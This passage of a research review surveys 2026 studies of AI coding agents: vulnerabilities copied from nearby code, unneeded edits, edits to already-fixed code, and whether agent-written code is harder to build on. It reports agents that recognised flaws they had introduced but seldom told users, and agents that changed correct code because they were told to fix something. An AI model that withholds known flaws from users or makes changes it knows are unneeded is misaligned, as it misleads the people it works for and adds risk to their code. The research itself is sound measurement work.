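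The 52 new vulnerabilities, which appeared in about 5% of the attempts, are the clearest collateral damage. In the omissions and inadequate repairs, the agent mostly failed to do the security work the task called for.

The tests and the search both limit what can be concluded from these numbers. Some functional tests checked little more than whether the code had the right structure and could load. The search detects familiar patterns, so it would probably miss a flaw like the fast refusal in Django, and the true number of silent failures may be higher. The counts also come from a model far weaker than current ones.

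Several of the seven agent programs assign a second copy of the model to review the first one's work, but these reviews stopped none of the 170 patches. The reviews may still be useful, because the count would not include patches that a reviewer corrected. The seven programs often made similar insecure choices, which suggests a common cause. The study cannot narrow that cause further because the programs shared the model, the tasks and most of the prompt wording.

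### Copying a flaw from the next file

Sun and colleagues found in two experiments that agents write less secure code when the nearby code is insecure. In each experiment, they changed only the security of the nearby code.

In each of the first experiment's 96 tasks, the agent wrote the server side of a web application. It worked in a folder that already held zero to five finished applications. The new application didn't depend on these neighbours, and the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour, and they attacked the agent's application with prepared exploits.

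The other experiment has 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked the agent to replace it. In each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one task than in the other. A solution succeeded if the project built and an input known to trigger the old error no longer triggered it.

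| Experiment | Comparison | Average change in success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | Insecure neighbours instead of none | −3.4 points | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Web applications | Secure neighbours instead of none | +4.4 points | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| C and C++ projects | Insecure similar code instead of secure | −35.4 points | −25.0 to −49.0 |

In one of the C tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol read a file that solved a similar problem. When the file checked that data would fit in the space reserved for it, the agent wrote the same check. When the researchers removed the check from the file, the agent left it out too, and the attack worked. Across all 20 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time with secure examples and 42% with insecure ones.

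The effect is much larger in C and C++, partly because the agent has to read existing code to write something that fits. The researchers also chose places with similar code elsewhere in the project. Their text search found such code for 253 of 804 candidates, so the 35-point difference doesn't apply to every task. Presumably, bad examples made the agent's code less secure and good examples made it more secure, and both contributed to the difference. In the web applications, where the two effects can be separated, they were about equally large.

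Agents copied specific flaws rather than writing less secure code in general. When the neighbouring code had only types of vulnerability that could not occur in the new application, the effects were small and inconsistent.

In C and C++, an instruction to follow the project's structure and style widened the difference in success rates beside secure and insecure code to 39–55 percentage points. A warning about bugs in existing code, or a general security reminder, reduced it to 11–32 points. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 100% of the time beside secure code and 68% of the time beside insecure code.

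In the web applications, the warning reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code more than the instruction to follow the existing style did, but it also reduced the benefit from secure neighbouring code. Agents apparently relied less on all existing code, whether or not it was secure.

The agents rarely told users about the flaws they had copied. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review its vulnerable code, it identified the flaw in 64.2% of cases, but it had raised the concern in its final message in only 11.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 75.8% and zero. The request for a review may have helped the agents find the flaws, because it suggested that something was wrong.

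### Which explanation fits

The original SusVibes results gave little sign that better models leave fewer vulnerabilities in the code they get working, as they should if poor ability caused these vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues compared four models on tasks that all four had solved, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest at building features, wrote secure code most often, in 30.4% of cases, compared with 21.4% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, and 18.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved at most 37 tasks with any agent software, so each comparison used very few cases.

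The later results show that security can improve without a higher pass rate. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both have a working rate of 73.7% in Endor Labs' scores, but Opus 5's working patches are secure more than twice as often. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 5's working rate would be 92.2% if its copied solutions counted. Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, the share of working patches that were secure stayed flat. Together, these results suggest that the ability to pass functional tests and the tendency to write secure code develop separately.

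This fits the mild version of the reward explanation, which predicts that training on tests leaves bad habits unchanged. Anthropic may have addressed security in some other way before Opus 5, but the improvement could also come from different training data, greater general ability or undetected memorization of the fixes.

The checking explanation accounts for some cases. Fable 5.1 was the only model in Endor Labs' tests to solve a task from Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. The original code let anyone on the network read an error log that could contain private information. According to Compagna, the agent read the project's login code before editing anything, noticed that the simplest way to serve the file would skip the login, and chose another way. But making more tool calls doesn't by itself make patches more secure. Opus 5 used 75 tool calls per task and Fable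 5.1 used 42, yet their working patches were secure about equally often.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues provide the strongest causal evidence that agents' inputs explain the vulnerabilities, because only the surrounding code differed. Instructions also helped these newer models more than the hints helped Claude Sonnet 4. A general reminder substantially improved the security of web applications that had no neighbouring code to copy. But Endor Labs' agents left most of their working patches insecure despite the same kind of reminder.

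People write these vulnerabilities too, which is why the benchmarks exist. None of the studies measured how often programmers would make the same mistakes today. A text search of deployed pull requests found suspicious security patterns less often in agents' code than in human code, but such a search would miss most of the flaws described here.

None of these benchmarks varies the reward used in training. SusVibes tasks are constructed so that the functional tests pass on both the vulnerable human code and the repaired version, so a reward based on those tests would score the two equally. Zhao and colleagues leave rewards that account for security to future work.

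## Edits that the task did not require

A reviewer can see every line a patch changes, so an unneeded edit is easier to find than a vulnerability. Judging whether an edit was needed is harder, because two good programmers may fix the same bug in different ways. Zhu, Lim and Kan avoided this problem in their September 2026 benchmark by breaking correct programs themselves, so they knew the smallest fix in advance.

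### Measuring an edit against a known fix

Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python functions with tests from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They planted one or two small errors in each function, such as `<=` in place of `<` or a list index off by one, and kept the function only if it then failed its tests. Undoing the errors repairs the function, which requires changing only a single token in half of the tasks and never affects more than two lines.

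The size of an edit is the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old program into the new one. Dividing by the length of the longer program gives a distance $d$ between 0 and 1. If $C$ is the corrupted function, $G$ the original and $M$ the model's repair, the *excess edit distance* is

$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Suppose the function has 100 tokens and the bug is one wrong token, so $d(G, C)$ is 0.01. A model that corrects the token and also inserts 60 new ones has made 61 changes, and the longer program has 160 tokens. The repair's distance is 61/160, or 0.38, and its excess is 0.37. A repair as small as the known fix has an excess of zero. The measure ignores comments and formatting, so it would not count the 140 reformatted lines in `billing.py`.

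The researchers also measured *added cognitive complexity*, which is the repaired function's cognitive complexity score minus the original function's. The score rises with each branch and loop, and rises faster when they are nested, so the difference measures how much harder the repair has made the code to follow. Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, without knowing which models had written them, to check whether these numbers match what programmers care about. When a majority preferred one repair, it had the smaller excess distance 95% of the time for ease of review and 97% of the time for faithfulness to the original. The preferred repair had less added complexity much less often, in 73% of pairs for ease of review and 69% for faithfulness, counting only pairs where added complexity differed.

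### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One function in the benchmark has an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled curves. The one-line fix passes the same five tests, so none of these additions were needed to pass them.

Five leading models produced 530 passing repairs with an excess distance of at least 0.5, and Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify them. It found broad input checks or fallbacks in 64% of them and a rewritten calculation in 63%. In 35%, the repair changed what the function returned or did, which may be a regression as well as an unneeded edit. For example, one function wrote processor usage to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed its bugs but made it write a single list instead, so a program that reads the file line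 by line would probably stop working.

Newer models do not always edit less. The next table shows the average excess distance for successive models from three developers. Each model had reasoning off or set to its minimum and received a plain request to fix the function.

| Developer | Oldest model | Middle model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 0.278 | Claude Sonnet 4: 0.151 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.101 |
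| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.310 | GPT-5: 0.397 | GPT-5.5: 0.299 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 0.201 | V3.1: 0.235 | V3.2: 0.275 |

All three developers probably relied more on reinforcement learning with tests over this period, though they don't publish enough detail to confirm it. If they did, the increase coincided with smaller edits at Anthropic and larger ones at DeepSeek. A test-based reward may still encourage over-editing, but something else in the training must be able to outweigh it.

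### What changes the size of an edit

The short request to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131. In a function of average length, that is a drop from roughly 27 unneeded tokens to 17. The distance fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. Added complexity fell by 27%.

The models still differed after the request. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.299 to 0.157, more than twice the 0.070 that Claude Opus 4.7 scored without being asked.

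Reasoning before editing had mixed effects. With the plain request, most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared made slightly smaller edits when they reasoned first, but Claude Opus 4.7 made slightly larger ones and GPT-5.5 added considerably more complexity. When the request also asked for restraint, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made DeepSeek V3.2's edits larger.

Larger models did not consistently over-edit less, either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger versions generally fixed more bugs, but the excess distance rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. These models could help test the reward explanation. If their developers used little reinforcement learning on tests, the over-editing must have another source, such as the human code the models learned from. Zhu and colleagues do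 not describe how the models were trained, so their results cannot settle the question.

### How many of the edited lines were needed

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), or PDB, also plants bugs in working programs, but measures *edit precision*, the share of edited lines that were needed for the fix. If a bug needs one changed line and the patch changes ten, the precision is 10%. The benchmark also accepts up to two extra lines per bug if the model's fix depends on them.

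Its main set has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of them, but only 40% of the lines it edited were needed, even though it was told to make minimal changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed equally often, and 72% of its edited lines were needed. When GPT-5.1-Codex was not told to make minimal changes, less than 20% of its edited lines were needed.

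These percentages are probably lower than they would be on ordinary bugs, because the researchers removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. Lines edited in a failed attempt to fix a bug also count as unneeded, so precision partly measures whether the fix works. But failed fixes can't explain why two models with the same pass rate differ by 32 points in precision.

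A smaller set of 484 programs has bugs that span several lines, and almost half of these programs come from real repositories. Here the newer models did better than their predecessors on both measures:

| Model | Passed the tests | Edited lines needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 77.8% |
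| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% |

The researchers also gave models up to three attempts at each program and showed them the tests and error messages from each run. The models fixed more bugs, but their precision stayed the same or fell. Even the agent program Claude Code reached only about 50% precision. This fits the reward explanation, which predicts that agents will repair a reported fault without making cleaner patches. However, the feedback was only about failing tests, so it gave the models no reason to make smaller edits.

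### Code that needs no fix

Sometimes an agent is asked to fix code that is already correct, for example when a user reports a bug that somebody has already fixed. The agent should then leave the code alone, because changing it adds work and risk for no benefit. The *no-op rate* is how often a model makes no changes in such cases.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, used FixedBench to measure how often agents make unneeded changes to code. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the human fix to each project, and then gave agents the original bug report. The agents could have found the fix in the project's history, where it was the latest commit. The researchers did not count changes to tests, comments or documentation, but the five models still made unneeded code changes in 35–65% of the tasks.

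The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the no-op rate:

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Poor checking explains some of these edits. When Sonnet 4.6 received only the bug report, it had recognised that the bug was already fixed in 26% of the cases where it changed the code and 91% of the cases where it left the code alone. The last two instructions in the table led it to recognise this almost equally often (in 80% and 81% of tasks), but its no-op rates still differed by 15 points. Some agents evidently knew that the bug was gone and edited the code because they had been told to fix something. A language model classified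 the agents' behaviour for this analysis, so the percentages are approximate.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning causes this bias, because its tasks almost always require a change, but they did not train a model to test this. Giving one model more time to reason raised its no-op rate only from 62% to 66%, which could be chance.

Sonnet 4.6 also left more bugs unfixed when the instructions allowed it to change nothing. In 150 other tasks, the project contained a wrong fix that still needed correcting. The agent left the code unchanged in 71% of these tasks when it had only the bug report, and in 81% when it also had this permission. The permission made the agent more cautious but not much better at telling a good fix from a bad one.

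### Editing another model's code

Programmers often switch between models, so a model may have to edit code that another one wrote. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make larger edits to each other's code than to their own. They had five models write their own versions of functions from open-source Rust projects. Each model then had to make a change that the project's developers had once made, both to its own version and to the other models' versions.

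The researchers scored each edit from 0 to 1, where 0 was the smallest edit any of the five models made on that task and 1 the largest. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.24 on its own code and 0.27 to 0.38 on the other models' code. The four models with downloadable weights edited their own code less in 14 of 16 comparisons, although only seven of these differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern. The set of tasks also differed from model to model, because each could write a working version of only some functions.

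Olmo3 7B renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated change. The tests pass with either name, so a test-based reward would neither encourage nor discourage the new one. A model's preference for one style more likely comes from the code it learned from than from the reward.

A strict prompt that listed what to leave alone, including variable names, did little to reduce Olmo3 7B's edits. Its average edit to Qwen3.5's code fell only from 0.54 to 0.53, and its average edit to Haiku's code grew. This small model may follow instructions less well than the leading models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

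Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo3 7B with GRPO and a reward that shrinks as the edit grows:

$$R = R_{\text{exec}} \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\, D_m / D_h}$$

$R_{\text{exec}}$ measures whether the code builds and passes its tests. $D_m$ and $D_h$ are the sizes of the model's edit and the developers' edit, based on the number of characters and lines changed. A fully successful edit scores 0.75 if it is as large as the developers' edit and 0.23 if it is ten times as large.

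After training, the average size of Qwen3.5's code edits fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. Edits also shrank on tasks the model solved both before and after training, so the drop was not just due to the model skipping difficult changes.

However, the trained model returned the code unchanged in 20% of cases, and when a task required renaming something throughout a function, it often left the old name in place. The reward may help to explain this. When unchanged code builds and still passes the tests that it passed before, $R_{\text{exec}}$ can be as high as 0.6 and the size penalty is almost zero. The total reward can then be about 0.6, compared with 0.75 for a fully successful edit as large as the developers'. But the code returned unchanged built in only 19–37% of cases, depending on which model had written it. The experiment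 shows that a reward can reduce over-editing, but not that a test-based reward causes it, because the researchers did not train a second copy on tests alone.

### Unneeded edits in whole repositories

Most of these tests use single functions. In a repository, an agent can also add tests, update documentation or change other files, so the total size of a patch is a poor measure of over-editing. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared passing patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' fixes. The median system changed 2.2 times as many lines as the developers did.

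In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) found a similar ratio of 2.3 for 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the difference came from tests that the agents had added. When they counted only code, the median model changed 14% fewer lines than the developers did. All three work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes Copilot CLI, the agent software they used.

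Researchers split each passing patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the hidden tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. Across 6,728 patches from SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% for the developers.

Tests miss some necessary behaviour, so the researchers had a language model write extra checks for the blocks that had seemed unneeded. They ran these checks on the agent's patch with and without the block, and on the developers' patch:

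| Effect of the agent's block | Share of 3,559 blocks |
|---|---|
| Same change in behaviour as in the developers' patch | 35.5% |
| Change in behaviour that the developers' patch does not make | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or different from both versions | 8.5% |
| No difference found | 11.5% |

The first group was useful code that the hidden tests didn't cover. The second group, which comes closest to collateral damage, had 1,586 blocks, or about one for every four patches. In the `read_report` example, it would include the switch from `None` to an empty string.

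If the first group counts as needed, the comparison reverses, and 7.5% of the agents' blocks are unneeded against 3% of the developers'. But this version favours the developers because their own patch is the standard, so any block of theirs that changes behaviour counts as needed, even if nobody asked for it. When Goel and colleagues counted every change in behaviour as needed, for agents and developers alike, the agents again had a slightly smaller share of unneeded blocks. So it is unclear whether current agents over-edit more than people do in real projects.

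The method also misses some over-editing. If a model rewrites a whole function in one continuous block, undoing the block also removes the fix, so the method counts the whole block as needed. It might not have caught GPT-5.4's 60 extra lines.

Changes to unrelated files are harder to count, since a fix can legitimately affect several files. The closest figure in this study is the 18% of the agents' code blocks that were outside every function the developers had changed. Those blocks may have been in the same file or another, and some were necessary parts of a different solution. Edits that changed only comments or formatting, like those in `billing.py`, made up 5% of the edits that were not needed to pass the hidden tests. FrontierCode catches changes to unrelated files only where a maintainer has limited which files an agent may touch.

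Models with similar pass rates again behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the pass rate had almost no relation to unneeded code. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages, however, models that solved more tasks also left more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Training for higher pass rates could produce this correlation if it also encouraged extra code, but so could the many other differences between the models.

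Agents rarely left these blocks behind by accident. 83% of the unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was writing its intended fix, and only 4% came from steps in which it was exploring the code or looking for the bug. When the researchers asked models to justify each part of their finished patches, the models removed 36% of the unneeded blocks, which suggests that they can identify some over-editing when asked but still keep most of it.

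### When a larger edit is justified

Some large edits are valid solutions that differ from the reference solution. One reviewer, who did not know which models had written the code, examined 100 passing repairs from Zhu and colleagues' benchmark that had a high excess distance. The reviewer found clearly unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide on four, so 82.3% of the 96 clear cases were over-edited. In PDB, about 2% of the passing patches with low precision fixed real bugs that the benchmark's own solutions still contained.

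Extra input checks can also be worth having. The careful version of `read_report` checks that the path stays inside the reports folder, which prevents the path traversal. Neither of the example's tests requires that check, so a measure based on those tests would count it as unneeded. But a check that can never fail only gives the reviewer more to read.

The tests that agents add make their patches look large, but they are often useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the project's existing tests in the same files. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's hidden tests missed.

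Shrinking a finished patch can break it. Luo and colleagues tried several existing ways, including prompts, to shrink patches from four repair systems. Each reduced the number of solved tasks by between 49 and 217. Goel and colleagues deleted every code block that neither the agent's tests nor the project's existing tests required. This removed 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks it deleted were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. Most of the needed code it deleted handled behaviour that neither set of tests covered.

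## Whether agent-written code is harder to build on

The hard-coded folder name in `read_report` does no harm until somebody moves the reports, so tests run on the day of the patch can't catch the problem. One way to measure this kind of harm is to give an agent the same follow-up task on two versions of a project, one previously written by people and one by an agent, and compare how often it succeeds in each.

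Two studies seem to disagree on whether agent-written code is harder to build on. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did worse on agent code than on human code, even when the agent code had passed its tests. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss once the earlier code passed its tests. If working agent code is hard to extend, teams need to review or rewrite patches that already pass. If the trouble comes from what earlier patches broke or left unfinished, running more tests after each change would catch much of it.

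### Two versions of the same functions

Patel and colleagues call their method CodeThread. They started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and turned each into two steps:

1. They emptied some of the project's functions, keeping only the names and parameters. A language model wrote a description of what the missing code had done, and an agent rewrote the functions from it.
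2. An agent with the same model then worked on the benchmark's original issue twice, once on its own version of the functions and once on the human version.

The rewritten functions had to pass every pass-to-pass test, which showed that they restored the tested behaviour. They also had to fail every fail-to-pass test, so that the original issue still needed solving.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. On the tasks where all four could be compared, they succeeded less often on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the other combinations cover only 16 tasks, so a single task changes the result by 6 points.

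The published counts for all tasks give a steadier estimate. Across about 2,560 comparisons, agents solved 53.2% of the tasks when building on human code and 48.1% when building on agent code, a loss of 5.1 percentage points. The loss was about 9 points for GLM 4.7, 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and 1 for GPT-5. GLM 4.7's results on SWE-Bench Pro account for a third of the net loss.

The human and agent versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, of which 292 (64.3%) favoured human code. Patel and colleagues ran each version only once, so many of these differences are probably due to chance. If chance accounts for all 162 cases that favoured agent code, it should also account for about as many of those that favoured human code. That would leave roughly 130 failures attributable to the agent's earlier code.

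### What distinguished the failures

Patel and colleagues applied four standard measures of complexity and length to the rewritten functions, and none helped to predict which version would be easier to build on. One of these was *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent routes through a function. If it captures what matters, an agent's function with many more branches than the human one should be harder to extend.

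Differences in how the functions checked their inputs or handled errors predicted the outcome better. When the agent's version differed from the human one in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). An agent might add a check that raises an error on an input the original accepted, or supply `None` where the original would have raised an error, much as the `read_report` patch returned an empty string instead of `None`. The first step's tests pass because none of them covers the difference.

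These are changes in behaviour, so they are closer to untested regressions than to bad style. The study is therefore closer to Pan and colleagues' position than its title suggests.

But such changes explain only part of the loss. In 262 of the failures on agent code, the rewritten functions differed from the human ones in more than wording. A language model judged whether the difference had caused each failure and attributed 54 of them (20.6%) to it. If those 54 attempts had succeeded, the overall loss would have been about 3 points instead of 5. The cause of the other failures is unknown, although many were probably due to luck.

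When agents added more lines to their own code in the second step than they did to human code, they also tended to fail on their own code. Their code may have needed a larger change, or they may have misunderstood the problem and written more as a result.

### When the earlier work already fails its tests

Pan and colleagues used requests from real project histories instead of emptied functions. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three requests from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third requests twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Each attempt starts a new conversation, so only the code carries over. Pan and colleagues tested five agent programs, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

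Agents' success rate on later requests was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). It was lower for all ten combinations of program and model. On the first request, where both runs started from identical code, the success rate was 1.8 points higher in the runs where agents went on to build on their own code, so chance differences between runs do not explain the later gap.

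The next table groups the attempts by the state of the agent's code at the start. Each figure is the success rate on the agent's code minus the rate on the developers' code, in percentage points.

| Agent's code at the start | Paired attempts | New request solved | New request solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
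| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Passes earlier tests, and new request not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

In two-thirds of the cases, the agent inherited code that already failed earlier tests. Only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when agents started the same requests from the developers' code.

Many of the inherited test failures come from requests the agent never completed, rather than from damage to other code. When agents started their own sequences, they solved only about 43% of the first requests on average, and every failed first request left failing tests for the second. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding request.

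An agent's mistake in one task can make it fail the next. In unidiff, a library for reading patches, an agent had to write a function that accepts a patch as text. The function removed the line endings when it split the text into lines, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept text too. When the agent started from its own code, it copied its earlier method and failed again, but when it started from the developers' code, it copied their correct method and passed.

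Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code that passes earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code. Their evidence is the +2.7 points in the last row (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). A loss of more than half a point on that measure is unlikely.

The result for the new request alone is less reassuring. Agents solved it 1.1 points less often on agent code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of 3 points is still plausible. The two results differ because agents working on their own code had fewer cases where they solved the new request but broke something older.

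### A passing patch that caused trouble later

One of the cases in SWE-Maintain resembles the hard-coded folder name. The project is parse_crontab, a Python library that reads schedules for automatic jobs. An agent had to make the library work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers had solved this at the top of the file, with code like this:

```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
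    xrange = range
    _number_types = (int, float)
```

After that, any code in the file could use `xrange` and `_number_types`. The agent instead replaced the old names only inside the function the request concerned. Its patch passed the tests for this request and the next one.

Later code from the project's history used both names elsewhere in the file. The third request was to accept `sun` as the end of a range of weekdays. Eight of ten tests then failed on the agent's version because code unrelated to weekdays used names that did not exist.

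More tests on the first request might not have caught this, because the code that failed didn't exist yet. So some working patches do make later work harder, whatever the average effect is. The case is a little unfair to the agent, though, because programmers working from its version would have seen that the names were missing and defined them or written the later code differently.

Pan and colleagues also examined whether six properties of an agent's earlier patch, such as its size or the number of other functions that depended on it, made the next request harder. None was clearly associated with failure. But only 36 requests in this group succeeded on the developers' code and failed on the agent's, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

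### Why the two results differ

CodeThread also required the agent's first step to pass existing tests, so inherited failures can't explain its 5-point loss in the way they explain most of the loss in SWE-Maintain. The studies differ in several other ways:

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 78, in ten languages | 50, all in Python, with a median of 1,744 lines |
| Typical later task | 3.3 files and 6.3 functions (averages) | One file and 17 changed lines (medians) |
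| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Comparisons where earlier tests passed | About 2,560 | 619 |
| Difference on agent code | −5.1 points | +2.7 points, or −1.1 for the new task alone |

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If every comparison in CodeThread were independent, the 95% interval for its loss would run from about 3.5 to 6.7 points. The true interval is wider because the four models attempted many of the same tasks. CodeThread counts a task as solved only if existing tests still pass, so its result is more comparable to SWE-Maintain's +2.7, and the intervals for those two results are well apart. Even SWE-Maintain's interval for the new task alone barely overlaps with CodeThread's.

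Task size probably accounts for part of the difference, because a small request may give an agent few chances to run into oddities in earlier code. In CodeThread, the pooled loss was 3.1 points on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which are the closest in size to those in SWE-Maintain, and 6.4 points on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the human solution changes more than five files on average. Among the tasks all four models shared, the average loss was largest for refactoring (8.2 points) and smallest for bug fixes (4.1 points).

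The tests for the earlier step also differ. In SWE-Maintain, each earlier request has its own fail-to-pass tests, which must exercise the requested change. CodeThread relies on pass-to-pass tests, which may never call the rewritten function, or may never call it with an unusual input. Some code that passes in CodeThread may therefore contain faults that SWE-Maintain would have recorded as failures. The changes in error handling fit this explanation.

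CodeThread's selection of tasks may also bias the comparison against agent code. If the original issue reports a bug in one of the emptied functions and the agent's rewritten version doesn't have that bug, the researchers drop the case, because there is nothing left to solve in the second step. This removes some of the best agent code from the comparison. Patel and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and report that this filter kept a large majority of the tasks. But together with the requirement to restore the old behaviour, it left each model with only 186 to 233 of the 441 usable tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

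The models may also have memorized the human code during training, as Pan and colleagues note of their own study. An agent that has memorized a published fix can apply it directly to the human version but has to adapt it to its own version. The effect is probably stronger in CodeThread, because SWE-bench draws on popular projects.

Results also depend on the model. GPT-5 lost only 1 point in CodeThread, while GLM 4.7 lost 9. Cuadron and Gupta tested newer models and found that verified agent code was nearly as good to build on as human code.

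Working code written by an agent is probably little harder for the next agent to build on in small tasks and somewhat harder in large ones, partly because the first agent changed behaviour in ways the tests missed. Both studies are evidence against the idea that the main problem is needlessly complex code. More tests would help catch changed behaviour, but they would have to cover things like rejected inputs and error types, which people also seldom test.

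### Decline over many edits

Two or three steps may be too few for bad structure to matter. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write programs from scratch and then extend them several times, with 36 problems split into 196 stages. The agent is told only the program's required external behavior, so it has to choose the structure itself and work with that choice in later stages.

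In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it.

Orlanski and colleagues measured *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They gave each function $f$ a weight:

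$$\operatorname{mass}(f) = \operatorname{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\operatorname{SLOC}(f)}$$

Here CC is the cyclomatic complexity and SLOC the number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67. A second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns.

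Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The first version read the user's options with a standard Python tool, while the last had a separate, nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

The researchers compared these programs with 473 Python projects on GitHub. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the GitHub projects. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs. But each of their steps added a substantial feature to a small new program, whereas a step in the established projects was a commit, which may change only a few lines. Nobody gave human programmers the same 36 problems, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the agents.

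The consequences of erosion are also less clear than its growth. Erosion had almost no correlation with success at the next stage (−0.018), and program length was a better predictor (−0.212). Erosion had a weak positive correlation with the cost of the next stage (0.167), so agents may do slightly more work on badly structured programs without failing more often. Complexity measures did not predict failure in CodeThread either.

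A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, such as very large functions and unnecessary checks, lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of stages with a fully correct program also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, the code started out better but still got worse from stage to stage.

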